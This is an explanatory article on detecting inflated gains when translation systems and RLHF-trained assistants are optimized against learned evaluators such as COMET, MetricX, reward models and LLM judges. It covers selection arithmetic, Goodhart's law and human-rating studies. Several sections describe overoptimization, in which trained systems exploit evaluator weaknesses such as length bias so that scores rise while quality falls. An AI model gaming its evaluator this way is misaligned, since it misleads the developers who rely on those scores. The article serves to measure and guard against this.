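# Detecting inflated gains when systems are optimized against learned evaluators

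## How learned evaluators score and steer language systems

A learned evaluator is a model trained on human judgments of quality to score another system's output. Machine translation researchers call these models metrics and use them to compare translation systems; COMET is the best known. Chatbot developers call them reward models and train assistants to score well on them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Learned evaluators also include LLM judges, which are general-purpose large language models prompted to grade outputs.

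Human ratings are slow and expensive. Learned evaluators are a substitute cheap enough that developers can also use their scores to filter training data, train systems or pick outputs. When developers use a score that tracks quality in these ways, it may rise more than quality does, and the excess is an inflated gain. This is easiest to see in machine translation, because professional translators can mark each error in a system's output.

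### The human scores underneath

Most of the ratings used to train today's translation metrics come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. In the simplest kind of rating, direct assessment (DA), a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT's direct assessments cover nearly 50 language pairs and that most of the raters were not experts. Some raters are harsher than others, so developers often rescale each rater's scores before training on them.

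Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) developed a version for WMT data in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read each segment (a sentence or short passage) in its document, highlight up to five errors, and give each a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

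Freitag and colleagues applied this to ten English-to-German entries from the 2020 competition, three of them by human translators. WMT's own raters had ranked one of the human translations last. The professionals ranked all three above every machine system, giving them 0.75 to 1.41 penalty points per segment, against 2.02 for the best machine system. Most automatic metrics also agreed better with the professionals than WMT's human raters did. So when raters fail to confirm a rise in a metric's score, the raters may be at fault.

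In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed ESA as a cheaper compromise. Annotators mark errors as minor or major, without categories, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In one example, a system translated the English sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension" as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". *Eingeben* means to enter something, such as a password. German needs *eintreten* here, which takes a different auxiliary, so both *habe* and *eingegeben* are wrong. The annotator marked both spans and gave the segment a score of 70. An MQM-style count would penalize this single mistake twice, deducting 10 points if both marks are major or 2 if both are minor. ESA annotators can avoid this double penalty because they choose the overall score themselves.

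To compare the protocols, Kocmi and colleagues had new annotators re-rate 13 sets of English-to-German translations from 2023. ESA and a repeat of MQM each ordered 94.9% of the system pairs as WMT's original MQM ratings had. But the new MQM annotators marked only 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 in the original ratings. Rankings seem to carry over from one panel of raters to another much better than absolute scores do. WMT (2026) now compares metrics with contrastive ESA scores, for which annotators judge several translations of the same source at once.

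### From word overlap to COMET and its relatives

For most of its history the field relied on BLEU, a lexical metric that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation and penalises output that is too short. A related metric, chrF, counts shared character sequences instead. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) explain in *BLEURT* that such metrics respond only to wording, so they give good paraphrases of the reference low scores. They also agree least with human raters when the competing systems are about equally good, which is when researchers most need help telling them apart.

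BLEURT, a learned metric, feeds the reference and the translation into BERT, a pretrained language model, and fits a final layer that predicts the human rating. Because ratings were scarce, the model was first trained on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by altering Wikipedia sentences. The BLEURT paper also warns of "quality drifts". A metric fitted to ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019, because those systems make different mistakes. Optimizing a system against a metric can cause the same kind of drift much faster.

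COMET adds the source text. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, start from XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on text in many languages, and pass the source, the translation and the reference through it separately. For each text they average the resulting word vectors into one sentence vector: *s* for the source, *h* for the translation, *r* for the reference. They then join six pieces into a single input:

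x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The products and differences highlight where the translation departs from the source or the reference. A small network called the regression head maps x to a predicted score ŷ, and training adjusts the whole model to reduce the squared error (y − ŷ)², where y is the human score.

Rei and colleagues also trained a ranking version on pairs of better and worse translations. On the English-to-German data of WMT 2019, its correlation with human judgments was 0.427, against 0.248 for BLEU. This correlation is the number of pairs a metric orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total. The ranking version therefore ordered roughly 71% of pairs correctly, a real improvement on roughly 62% for BLEU, but still got more than a quarter wrong.

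*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) scores translations without a reference, an approach called quality estimation (QE). QE suits optimization particularly well because a developer can apply it to any text in any quantity. The model encodes the source and translation together as one input, so it can relate words in one directly to words in the other. Besides scoring the sentence, some versions label each word OK or BAD. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger model that raised the correlation with human judgments by up to 10 points.

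XCOMET accepts the source, the reference or both, and predicts a score and the location of errors. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) describes a second head that labels each subword token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. XCOMET computes an MQM-style penalty from those labels, which supplies two ninths of the final score. Readers can therefore check part of the score against the text, which they can't do with COMET's single number.

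Google's MetricX also predicts one number on the MQM scale, where lower is better. MetricX-25 builds on Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) cut off part of the text in translations and checked whether metrics rated the shortened version worse than the intact one. MetricX-23 did so in only 58% of cases, when chance alone would give 50%. After training on artificial examples of such failures, the main 2024 version did so in 96%. A translation system optimized against MetricX-23 could have dropped text with little effect on its score.

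Learned metrics do not outperform simpler ones on every task. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that evaluators based on large language models were the best at ranking whole systems in the 2025 competition. On individual segments, however, the trained metrics ranked below chrF and two metrics that compare word vectors without training on human ratings. The organizers called this result surprising and could not fully explain it. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues have since found, in *CompactQE*, that open models under 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics at ranking systems when asked for scores, error marks and corrections in a single prompt.

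### Reward models and RLHF

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that text generation, unlike chess, has no rules that define the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers have to learn the reward from data. The data are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

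A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Its usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

Here y₊ is the answer the annotator chose, y₋ is the one they rejected, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas an MQM score of 3 corresponds to, say, three minor errors.

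RLHF in its standard form has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers written by people.
2. They sample several answers per prompt from that model, collect human comparisons and fit the reward model.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with a high reward, minus a penalty for straying from the model of step 1.

The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of outputs has moved from the old one's. Developers add it because the reward model learned from the answers in step 2 and normally stays fixed during step 3. The further the language model moves, the less its answers resemble those the annotators compared.

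### Four points where an evaluator steers a system

A learned evaluator can first steer a system through the choice of training data. A developer uses the evaluator to score a large collection of translations or answers, then trains the system on the best ones. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a WMT entry designed with this kind of data curation in mind. It prompts a commercial model to score segments cheaply and separate those with errors from those without. In this use, the evaluator's scores determine which examples the system learns to imitate, but the evaluator does not respond to the system's later output.

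A learned evaluator can also replace the human annotator in building preference pairs. The developer samples several outputs for one input, scores them with the evaluator, and labels a high-scoring one "chosen" and a low-scoring one "rejected". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the system on those pairs without a separate reward model. Direct Quality Optimization, a DPO variant published in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. Automatic metrics and human evaluation both confirmed the improvement, whereas many uses of a metric in training are not checked by human evaluation.

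When an evaluator serves as the reward during training, the system produces an output, the evaluator scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This repeats over thousands of steps. The third step of RLHF works this way, and translation metrics can also serve as the reward. Training can then produce outputs that exploit a weakness in the evaluator that no output in the original data would have revealed.

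Finally, an evaluator can choose among finished outputs while the system stays unchanged. In best-of-N, the system samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the translation that a metric rates most similar, on average, to the other candidates. These methods are common enough that *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the competition's automatic results may be biased in favour of systems that use them, and defers to the human ranking.

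Nothing stops a developer from using one metric at all four points and then reporting progress on the same metric.

### One kind of object, two research communities

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job. Both take generated text and return a score meant to match human preference, and both are prone to spurious cues such as length or a confident tone. Yet they are studied in separate fields that seldom cite each other. In an analysis of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other.

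Gehrmann then ran a translation metric on a test meant for reward models. RewardBench-M includes pairs of translations, and the evaluator must pick the one that people rated higher. Nobody had tried a translation metric on it. Gehrmann gave the harder pairs to the 2022 CometKiwi, with 550 million parameters, and compared it with the benchmark's two strongest models (accuracy in per cent):

| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
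|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi is clearly best in one of four translation directions, comes within a point of the best score in another, and does badly for translation into English. These results show that an old metric can serve as a reward model, but not that it is better in general. The opposite experiment, which used prompted language models as metrics, had a more one-sided result. In judging whether a summary is faithful to its article, a dedicated metric reached a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, while the best of several prompted models reached 0.50. Two of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed in 89% of cases, although human raters agree in only 73%. Evaluators can evidently agree because of shared tendencies as well as because they are right.

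If translation metrics and reward models are one kind of object, evidence of inflation in translation should be relevant to RLHF, but three differences limit how much. The first is that translation usually has a reference. In tests by Juraska and colleagues, adding the reference raised MetricX-25's average accuracy on segments by about one percentage point at most. The reference may matter more under optimization, because it is a fixed text that the optimized system had no part in writing. Open-ended chatbot requests have no such text. Translation references are also becoming less independent of machine translation, since WMT's 2026 references are machine output that people have corrected or an automatic procedure has selected.

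Quality is also defined more narrowly in translation, where the output should keep the meaning and read well. A reward model has to score many kinds of task, and its score also reflects whether an answer should have refused the request or avoided offence. Gehrmann notes that this depends on the policies of the company that trains the model. Two competent reward models may therefore disagree without either being wrong, so a gap between them is weaker evidence of inflation than a gap between two translation metrics.

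The most important difference between evaluating translations and evaluating long answers on arbitrary subjects is in the annotators. Professional translators can apply a common error scheme, and in 2020 their judgments overturned those of less careful raters. Gehrmann observes that expert raters for long answers are notoriously hard to hire, and reinforcement learning may also produce errors that people find harder to detect.

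## What counts as an inflated gain

To measure an inflated gain, a developer needs two systems and two sets of scores. One system is the baseline, which the evaluator had no part in producing. The other is the same system after the developer has selected or trained it to score well on the evaluator. In translation the baseline is often greedy decoding, in which the system takes the most probable next token each time. The evaluator and human raters then score both systems on the same inputs:

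inflated gain = rise in the evaluator's score − rise in human-judged quality

Both rises must be in the same units. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this quantity the "overstatement" of a gain and use "inflation" for the gap between one system's score and its true accuracy. The two can differ a lot. If an evaluator overrates both systems by 5 points, each score is inflated by 5 points but the gain is not overstated.

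### Four outcomes behind the same score

Suppose a metric's score improves by 1 point per segment on the MQM scale. Human raters might find any of the following:

| Outcome | Evaluator's gain | Human-judged gain | Inflated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Real but exaggerated gain | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No gain | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Loss (overoptimization) | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

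The sign of the human-judged gain matters more than the size of the inflated part to someone deciding whether to release the system. A system that improved by 0.4 according to human judges is worth keeping even if the metric showed a gain of 1.0. The size also matters when comparing two training methods, because the method with the more inflated gain can score higher on the metric without being better.

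The result also depends on the baseline. Quality may rise early in training and fall later, so a model can show a real but exaggerated gain over its starting point and a loss relative to a checkpoint from a thousand steps earlier.

Human scores also have sampling error. If raters find a gain of 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.5, this rules out only the possibility that the learned evaluator's reported gain is fully real. Reporting the result as "no gain" would be misleading, because it mostly shows that the sample was too small.

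### Putting metric points and human points on one scale

MetricX predicts MQM penalties, which makes it easy to subtract the human-rated gain from the metric's gain. The same annotators still have to rate both systems, because scores from a strict panel and a lenient one can differ by more than the gain.

Other evaluators need a conversion. One method is to run the evaluator on an anchor set, a collection of outputs that people have already rated, and rescale its scores so that their mean and standard deviation match the human ones. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends this whenever researchers introduce a new judge model, so that its scores are comparable with those of people and of older judges. If the judge's scores on the anchor set have mean m and standard deviation σₘ, and the human scores have mean h and standard deviation σₕ, then

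rescaled score = h + (σₕ / σₘ) × (score − m)

Rescaling leaves the judge's ranking of outputs unchanged. But σₘ includes the judge's errors as well as real differences in quality, so matching the spreads does not guarantee that a rescaled point is equivalent to a human point. The anchor set also has to resemble the outputs under test, and optimization can make those outputs differ from it.

Reward models have no natural unit, because only differences between their scores matter. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reward models with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. To make the scores comparable, they shifted every model's scores so that the starting system averaged 0 and set the variance of the gold scores to 1. They then rescaled the other models' scores so that the implied preference probabilities matched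 the gold model's as closely as possible.

Win rates from human raters can also be used to measure how much of a gain is inflated. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer an answer with a 2-point lead 88% of the time. If they prefer the optimized answers only 60% of the time, that corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points, and the other 1.6 points are inflated.

### Why the published conversion fails for optimized systems

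The best-known conversion for translation metrics uses agreement with raters instead of units of quality. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, gathered 6,530 pairs of systems that people had compared. For each size of metric difference they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often raters preferred the system with the higher score. They then fitted a smooth curve through the results. These are some of the differences a metric needs to reach a given rate of agreement:

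| Metric | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.63 | 3.05 | never |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 2.34 | never | never |

So if one system leads another by 0.94 COMET points, raters should agree about which is better in nine cases out of ten. The conversion doesn't give the size of the human-judged gain, which the subtraction above requires. At best, it could help rule out a loss.

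The table relating score differences to raters' preferences can't be trusted when the metric helped to produce the translations. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. They had Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation, produce 20 candidates for each English sentence in a Chinese test set, and used COMET to choose among them by MBR decoding. Compared with greedy decoding, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. By the table, the COMET rise of 1.16 means that raters would side with MBR decoding more than 90% of the time, while the chrF drop of 3.48 means that they would side with greedy decoding more than 90% of the time.

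These predictions contradict each other, and the usual reason for discounting lexical metrics doesn't apply. Kocmi and colleagues found that such metrics break down when they compare unrelated systems, but here the same model produced both sets of translations. Although chrF may underrate good paraphrases, the contradiction shows that at least one of the two conversions no longer holds. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion in individual segments, where COMET rose by almost 2 points on average even when chrF had not changed. They concluded that the published percentages can't be validly interpreted in this setting. Kocmi and colleagues had warned against evaluating a system with the metric used for its MBR decoding or for filtering its training data.

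In an ordinary comparison, a metric overrates some segments and underrates others, and over a thousand segments most of these errors cancel. When the metric has chosen every translation, the winners are disproportionately ones it overrates, so the errors are in the same direction in segment after segment and averaging doesn't remove them. A bigger test set doesn't help, and it makes the inflated gain look more solid, because the score difference stays about the same while the p-value falls.

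### The arithmetic of picking the best

A simple model gives the size of the effect. A system samples N candidate translations of one sentence. Each has a true quality Q, and the evaluator gives it the score

S = Q + e

where e is the evaluator's error. Assume that Q and e are independent and normally distributed, that Q has variance q² across the candidates, and that e has mean 0 and variance s². The scores then have variance q² + s², so their standard deviation is √(q² + s²).

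Now keep the candidate with the highest score. Let k be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2 for 25. The winner's score therefore exceeds the average candidate's by k standard deviations:

rise in score = k · √(q² + s²)

A high score is partly due to quality and partly due to a lucky error. With normal distributions the expected split follows the variances, so a fraction q²/(q² + s²) of the winner's lead is quality:

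rise in quality = k · q² / √(q² + s²)

The rest is the inflated gain, k · s² / √(q² + s²), and its share of the total rise is

inflated share = s² / (q² + s²)

If q² = s² = 1 and k = 2, the score rises by 2.83 and quality by 1.41, so half of the apparent gain is inflated. The first row below shows this case, and the others change one variance at a time.

| Variance of quality (q²) | Variance of error (s²) | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Inflated share |
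|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 80% |

The evaluator in the last row is no worse than in the first, but the candidates are more alike in quality, so its errors determine which one it selects. Here q² is the variance among candidates for the same input, not across a whole test set. A metric can correlate well with human scores across a test set because it can tell easy sentences from hard ones, yet its scores can still be mostly noise when it ranks 25 similar translations of one sentence.

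The inflated share can also be written as 1 − r², where r is the correlation between score and quality among those candidates. About half of the gain is inflated at r = 0.7, and three quarters at r = 0.5. The share does not depend on N. Going from 4 candidates to 16 (with q² = s² = 1) raises the inflated gain from 0.73 to 1.25, but the real gain grows by the same proportion.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this formula. Their systems are language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, score four rewrites on a small set of questions and keep the best if it beats the current version. The error in the scores comes from the small number of questions, and 600 further questions gave a good estimate of each rewrite's true effect. Across nine settings, the formula predicted the fraction of the winner's lead that was real, with an average error of 0.064. With only 16 questions, that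 fraction was between 1% and 51%.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts knew this effect long before learned evaluators existed. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, a shortfall they called the expected disappointment.

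If three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. A decision-maker who picks that option therefore expects a value of 0.85 on average but gets 0. This is the q² = 0 case of the formula above, where the whole rise is inflated.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper traced its figures to a faulty simulation. When neighbouring options differ by 1 unit of true value, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At 2 units it is 0.21, not 0.05, so even though the decision-maker picks the right option 92% of the time, they should still expect its true value to be lower than the estimate.

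The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average. In the model above, that means multiplying the winner's lead in score by q²/(q² + s²), which turns 2.83 into the correct 1.41. A developer can estimate this factor by having people rate several candidates per input. The correction is accurate only to the extent that the evaluator's errors on the optimized outputs resemble its errors on the rated ones.

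### Noise, fixed errors and drift

The symbol e covers mistakes that come about in different ways and need different checks.

Some of the error is random noise. An LLM judge that samples its verdict can give the same answer a 7 on one call and a 9 on the next. If developers choose the answer because of the lucky 9 and then report that 9, the reported score is inflated. Scoring the chosen answer again with a fresh call removes this part of the error. A finite test set has the same effect when developers use it to choose between systems. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 percentage points too high because the leaders were the luckiest of 173 entries. The median new record in 2025 beat the previous one by 0.8 points. In Hu and Tang's loops, which reuse the same questions for many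 rounds, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

COMET and most reward models, by contrast, are deterministic, so they make the same error every time they score a given text. MetricX-23, which barely distinguished shortened translations from complete ones, would miss the same omission on every run. The selection formula applies to these errors as it does to noise, because e still varies from one candidate to the next. But rescoring can't expose them, because it returns the same number. Only human raters can, or a different evaluator that doesn't make the same mistake.

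Errors can also grow during training. Best-of-N chooses among outputs that the system would have produced anyway, while reinforcement learning moves the outputs away from those that people rated. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour length because longer answers are always better in its training data. The system then learns to write answers so long that more words no longer help. They had seen models trained this way give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In the model above, this means that s² is no longer constant and the average of e is no longer 0.

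Judge scores can become misleading even when the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses the term "transport failure" for cases where a new system answers the same questions in a different style and the style triggers the judge's biases. The proposed test starts with a formula that predicts human ratings from judge scores. People rate some of the new system's outputs, and the developer checks whether their average rating matches the formula's average prediction for those outputs. If it doesn't, the developer should refit the formula or stop quoting absolute quality levels.

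A shrinkage factor estimated on the old outputs would fail this test too. If f was fitted to candidates for the same kinds of prompt, it already allows for high scores being partly luck, so the ordinary selection effect alone would not cause a failure. A clear failure therefore suggests that the evaluator's errors have changed.

### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, two of which match the errors above.

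Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Random judge noise and a metric's fixed errors can both produce it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that was only approximately right, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Another is a real change in the relation, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Errors that grow during training fall into this category. Best-of-N can also cause extremal Goodhart if N is large enough to turn up very unusual outputs.

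The other two mechanisms are causal, where intervening on a system breaks the link between measure and goal, and adversarial, where an agent with different goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues expected the causal mechanism to look like the regressional one in their experiments, and they thought their models were too weak for the adversarial one.

The distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart helps explain the fourth outcome, loss. In the normal model, an output's expected quality always increases with its score, because q²/(q² + s²) is positive, so stronger selection exaggerates the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues derived the same fraction but still saw quality fall in their experiments, and concluded that extremal Goodhart was probably the main cause.

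They also acknowledged another possible cause, that the noise may not be normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, measure = goal + error, with different error distributions. Normal errors do little harm. But if enormous errors are rare yet much more common than enormous differences in quality, the top candidate usually ranks first because of an enormous error, and among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with lower quality.

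In best-of-N, if the evaluator's errors are independent of quality, a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. The winners' average quality can therefore fall back toward that of a randomly chosen candidate but not below it, whatever the shape of the errors. So if human raters reliably prefer random samples to the winners, the evaluator must be favouring something bad. Greedy decoding is a tougher baseline because its output may already be better than a random sample, so best-of-N can lose to it without any such bias.

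### Holdout Best-of-N

Random noise is the only source of inflation that more scores from the same evaluator can remove. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives a method for doing this when a judge's scores vary from call to call. The judge scores each candidate K times, producing a table with one row per candidate and K columns. The method uses some columns to select a candidate and the others to evaluate it.

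Suppose there are two candidates and three columns, and that the judge's true average for both candidates is 5:

| Candidate | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5.67 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.33 |

The naive approach picks A and reports 5.67, which is too high. Holdout Best-of-N goes through the columns in turn:

- Columns 1 and 2 favour A, which scores 4 in column 3.
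- Columns 2 and 3 favour B, which scores 4 in column 1.
- Columns 3 and 1 favour A, which scores 5 in column 2.

The estimate is the average of the held-out scores, 4.33, which is too low for this table. But no score is used to select the candidate it evaluates, so the errors average out to zero over many such tables, unlike those of the naive approach.

The estimate describes a selector that uses two scores per candidate, although the table holds three. Shah and Li prove that this gap is unavoidable. When a fixed table holds K scores per candidate and the selector uses J, an estimate from the table can be unbiased for every possible pattern of independent noise only if J is smaller than K. Their proof uses a judge that only answers yes or no. The expected result of selecting on J scores and then evaluating the winner is a polynomial of degree J + 1 in each candidate's chance of a yes. The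 expected value of anything computed from K scores per candidate has degree at most K, so J + 1 can be at most K.

A developer who wants to select on all K scores can get around this by making one more call to score the winner after selection. This new score is unbiased. With 8 candidates and 4 scores each, this takes 33 calls instead of 32. One score is noisy, but the noise averages out over many prompts.

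A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In one simulation with 16 scores for each of 8 equally good candidates, where the selector could choose among all 8, the unbiased holdout estimate had a mean squared error of 0.182, against 0.150 for a biased estimate that reused the scores. When the selector saw only 4 of the 8 candidates at a time, the holdout estimate was more accurate, by 0.045 to 0.080.

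The method also needs each call to be independent. If the same noise raises all of a candidate's scores, it raises the held-out score too. In Shah and Li's simulation, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimate was 0.04 too high when 10% of the noise variance was common to all of a candidate's scores, and 0.24 too high when 80% was. Holding out a column achieves nothing in the limiting case of a deterministic metric, because all the columns are identical.

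All the experiments used synthetic scores, so how well real LLM judges meet the assumptions is unknown. Even if a judge meets them, the method recovers that judge's average opinion of the winner, not the opinion of human raters. In the earlier example with q² = s² = 1 and k = 2, if half of the error variance is noise and half is a fixed bias toward certain texts, the winner's score is 2.83 above average, a fresh score from the same judge would be 2.12 above average, and true quality is 1.41 above average. Rescoring removes half of the inflated gain, and further calls to the same judge cannot remove the rest.

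## Choosing translations by metric score: what human raters found

The selection formulas predict how much of a gain will be inflated, but not whether any real improvement over the usual output remains. Several machine translation teams have tested this by using a metric to choose among a system's candidate translations and asking people to rate the ones chosen. The early studies found real gains but also some clear failures. A larger study in 2024 found that choosing with a single metric usually didn't improve the translations and sometimes made them worse.

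### MBR decoding and QE reranking, step by step

Both methods start from N candidate translations of the same source and leave the translation system unchanged. QE reranking is best-of-N with a quality estimation model, which scores each candidate from the source alone. MBR decoding uses a metric that needs a reference, and takes its references from the system itself:

1. Take one candidate, h, and treat each of the other candidates as if it were a human reference. Researchers call these stand-ins pseudo-references.
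2. Score h against every pseudo-reference with the metric, known in this role as the utility metric.
3. Average the scores.
4. Do the same for every other candidate and keep the one with the highest average.

If u(h, y) is the metric's score for h with y as the reference, MBR decoding keeps the h with the highest value of

(1/M) · Σ u(h, y)

where the sum runs over the M pseudo-references. If the system's samples resemble what human translators would write, this average approximates the score that h would get against a typical human reference.

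Suppose a system produces three translations of the German sentence "Der Zug hat Verspätung", which means that the train is delayed. The scores here are invented:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train is delayed. | – | 90 | 62 | 76 | 84 |
| B: The train is running late. | 88 | – | 58 | 73 | 83 |
| C: The train has been cancelled. | 60 | 56 | – | 58 | 86 |

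MBR decoding keeps A. QE reranking keeps C, because the QE model scores it a few points too high and nothing offsets the error. MBR decoding compares the candidates with each other, which gives it some protection against a single outlier. But if the train had been cancelled in two of the three samples, MBR decoding would probably have kept one of those.

The protection takes a lot of computation. Choosing among three candidates takes three QE scores but six utility scores, and choosing among 1,000 takes 1,000 QE scores but about a million utility scores.

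### The early studies: real gains and some failures

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use neural metrics for MBR decoding. They saw three ways it could fail. The system's samples might not resemble human translations, the metric might be unreliable when its references are machine output, or a poor translation might score well even against a human reference. Researchers can check for the first two by scoring the chosen translation against a human reference, but detecting the third requires human raters.

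They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from a system with 375 million parameters. The baseline was beam search, which looks for the most probable translation by extending several partial ones in parallel. Professional translators then applied MQM to the English-to-German output, where a lower penalty is better:

| Method | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
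| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

MBR decoding with BLEURT significantly reduced the penalty assigned by human raters, by 18%, even though BLEU fell by almost 9 points. A developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the better system. A large drop in a lexical metric therefore doesn't by itself show that a learned metric's gain is false.

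The same experiments also produced overoptimization. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the BLEURT selection with a weaker system of 93 million parameters, its BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5, but the professionals' rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. QE reranking lowered human ratings even with the stronger system. Selecting with the 2020 version of COMET-QE raised that metric's own score from 36.0 to 60.6 but lowered the human rating from 4.47 to 4.05, and selecting with the 2021 version lowered it to 3.44. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. BLEURT scores, which were not used in the QE selection, fell both times, so in this case a held-out metric correctly indicated the decline in quality.

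A year later the same kind of check failed. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, reranked up to 200 candidates with COMET-QE on four test sets and asked annotators to rate the results from 1 to 5. These are the changes relative to beam search, with COMET and BLEURT multiplied by 100:

| Test set | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | Human rating |
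|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (news) | +2.2 | +0.8 | −4.0 | −0.09 |
| English to Russian (news) | +8.5 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −0.37 |
| English to German (talks) | +10.4 | +2.1 | −1.3 | −0.01 |
| English to French (talks) | +7.4 | +1.0 | −2.3 | −0.29 |

COMET is closely related to the selecting metric, so its rise is weak evidence of better translations. A different team developed BLEURT, and its score also rose every time, but the human rating never did. The candidates may explain the difference from the earlier study. Freitag and colleagues sampled from the system's full distribution, which includes nonsense that BLEURT detects. Fernandes and colleagues used methods that leave out improbable wordings, so the remaining mistakes were probably subtler and more likely to be missed by both metrics.

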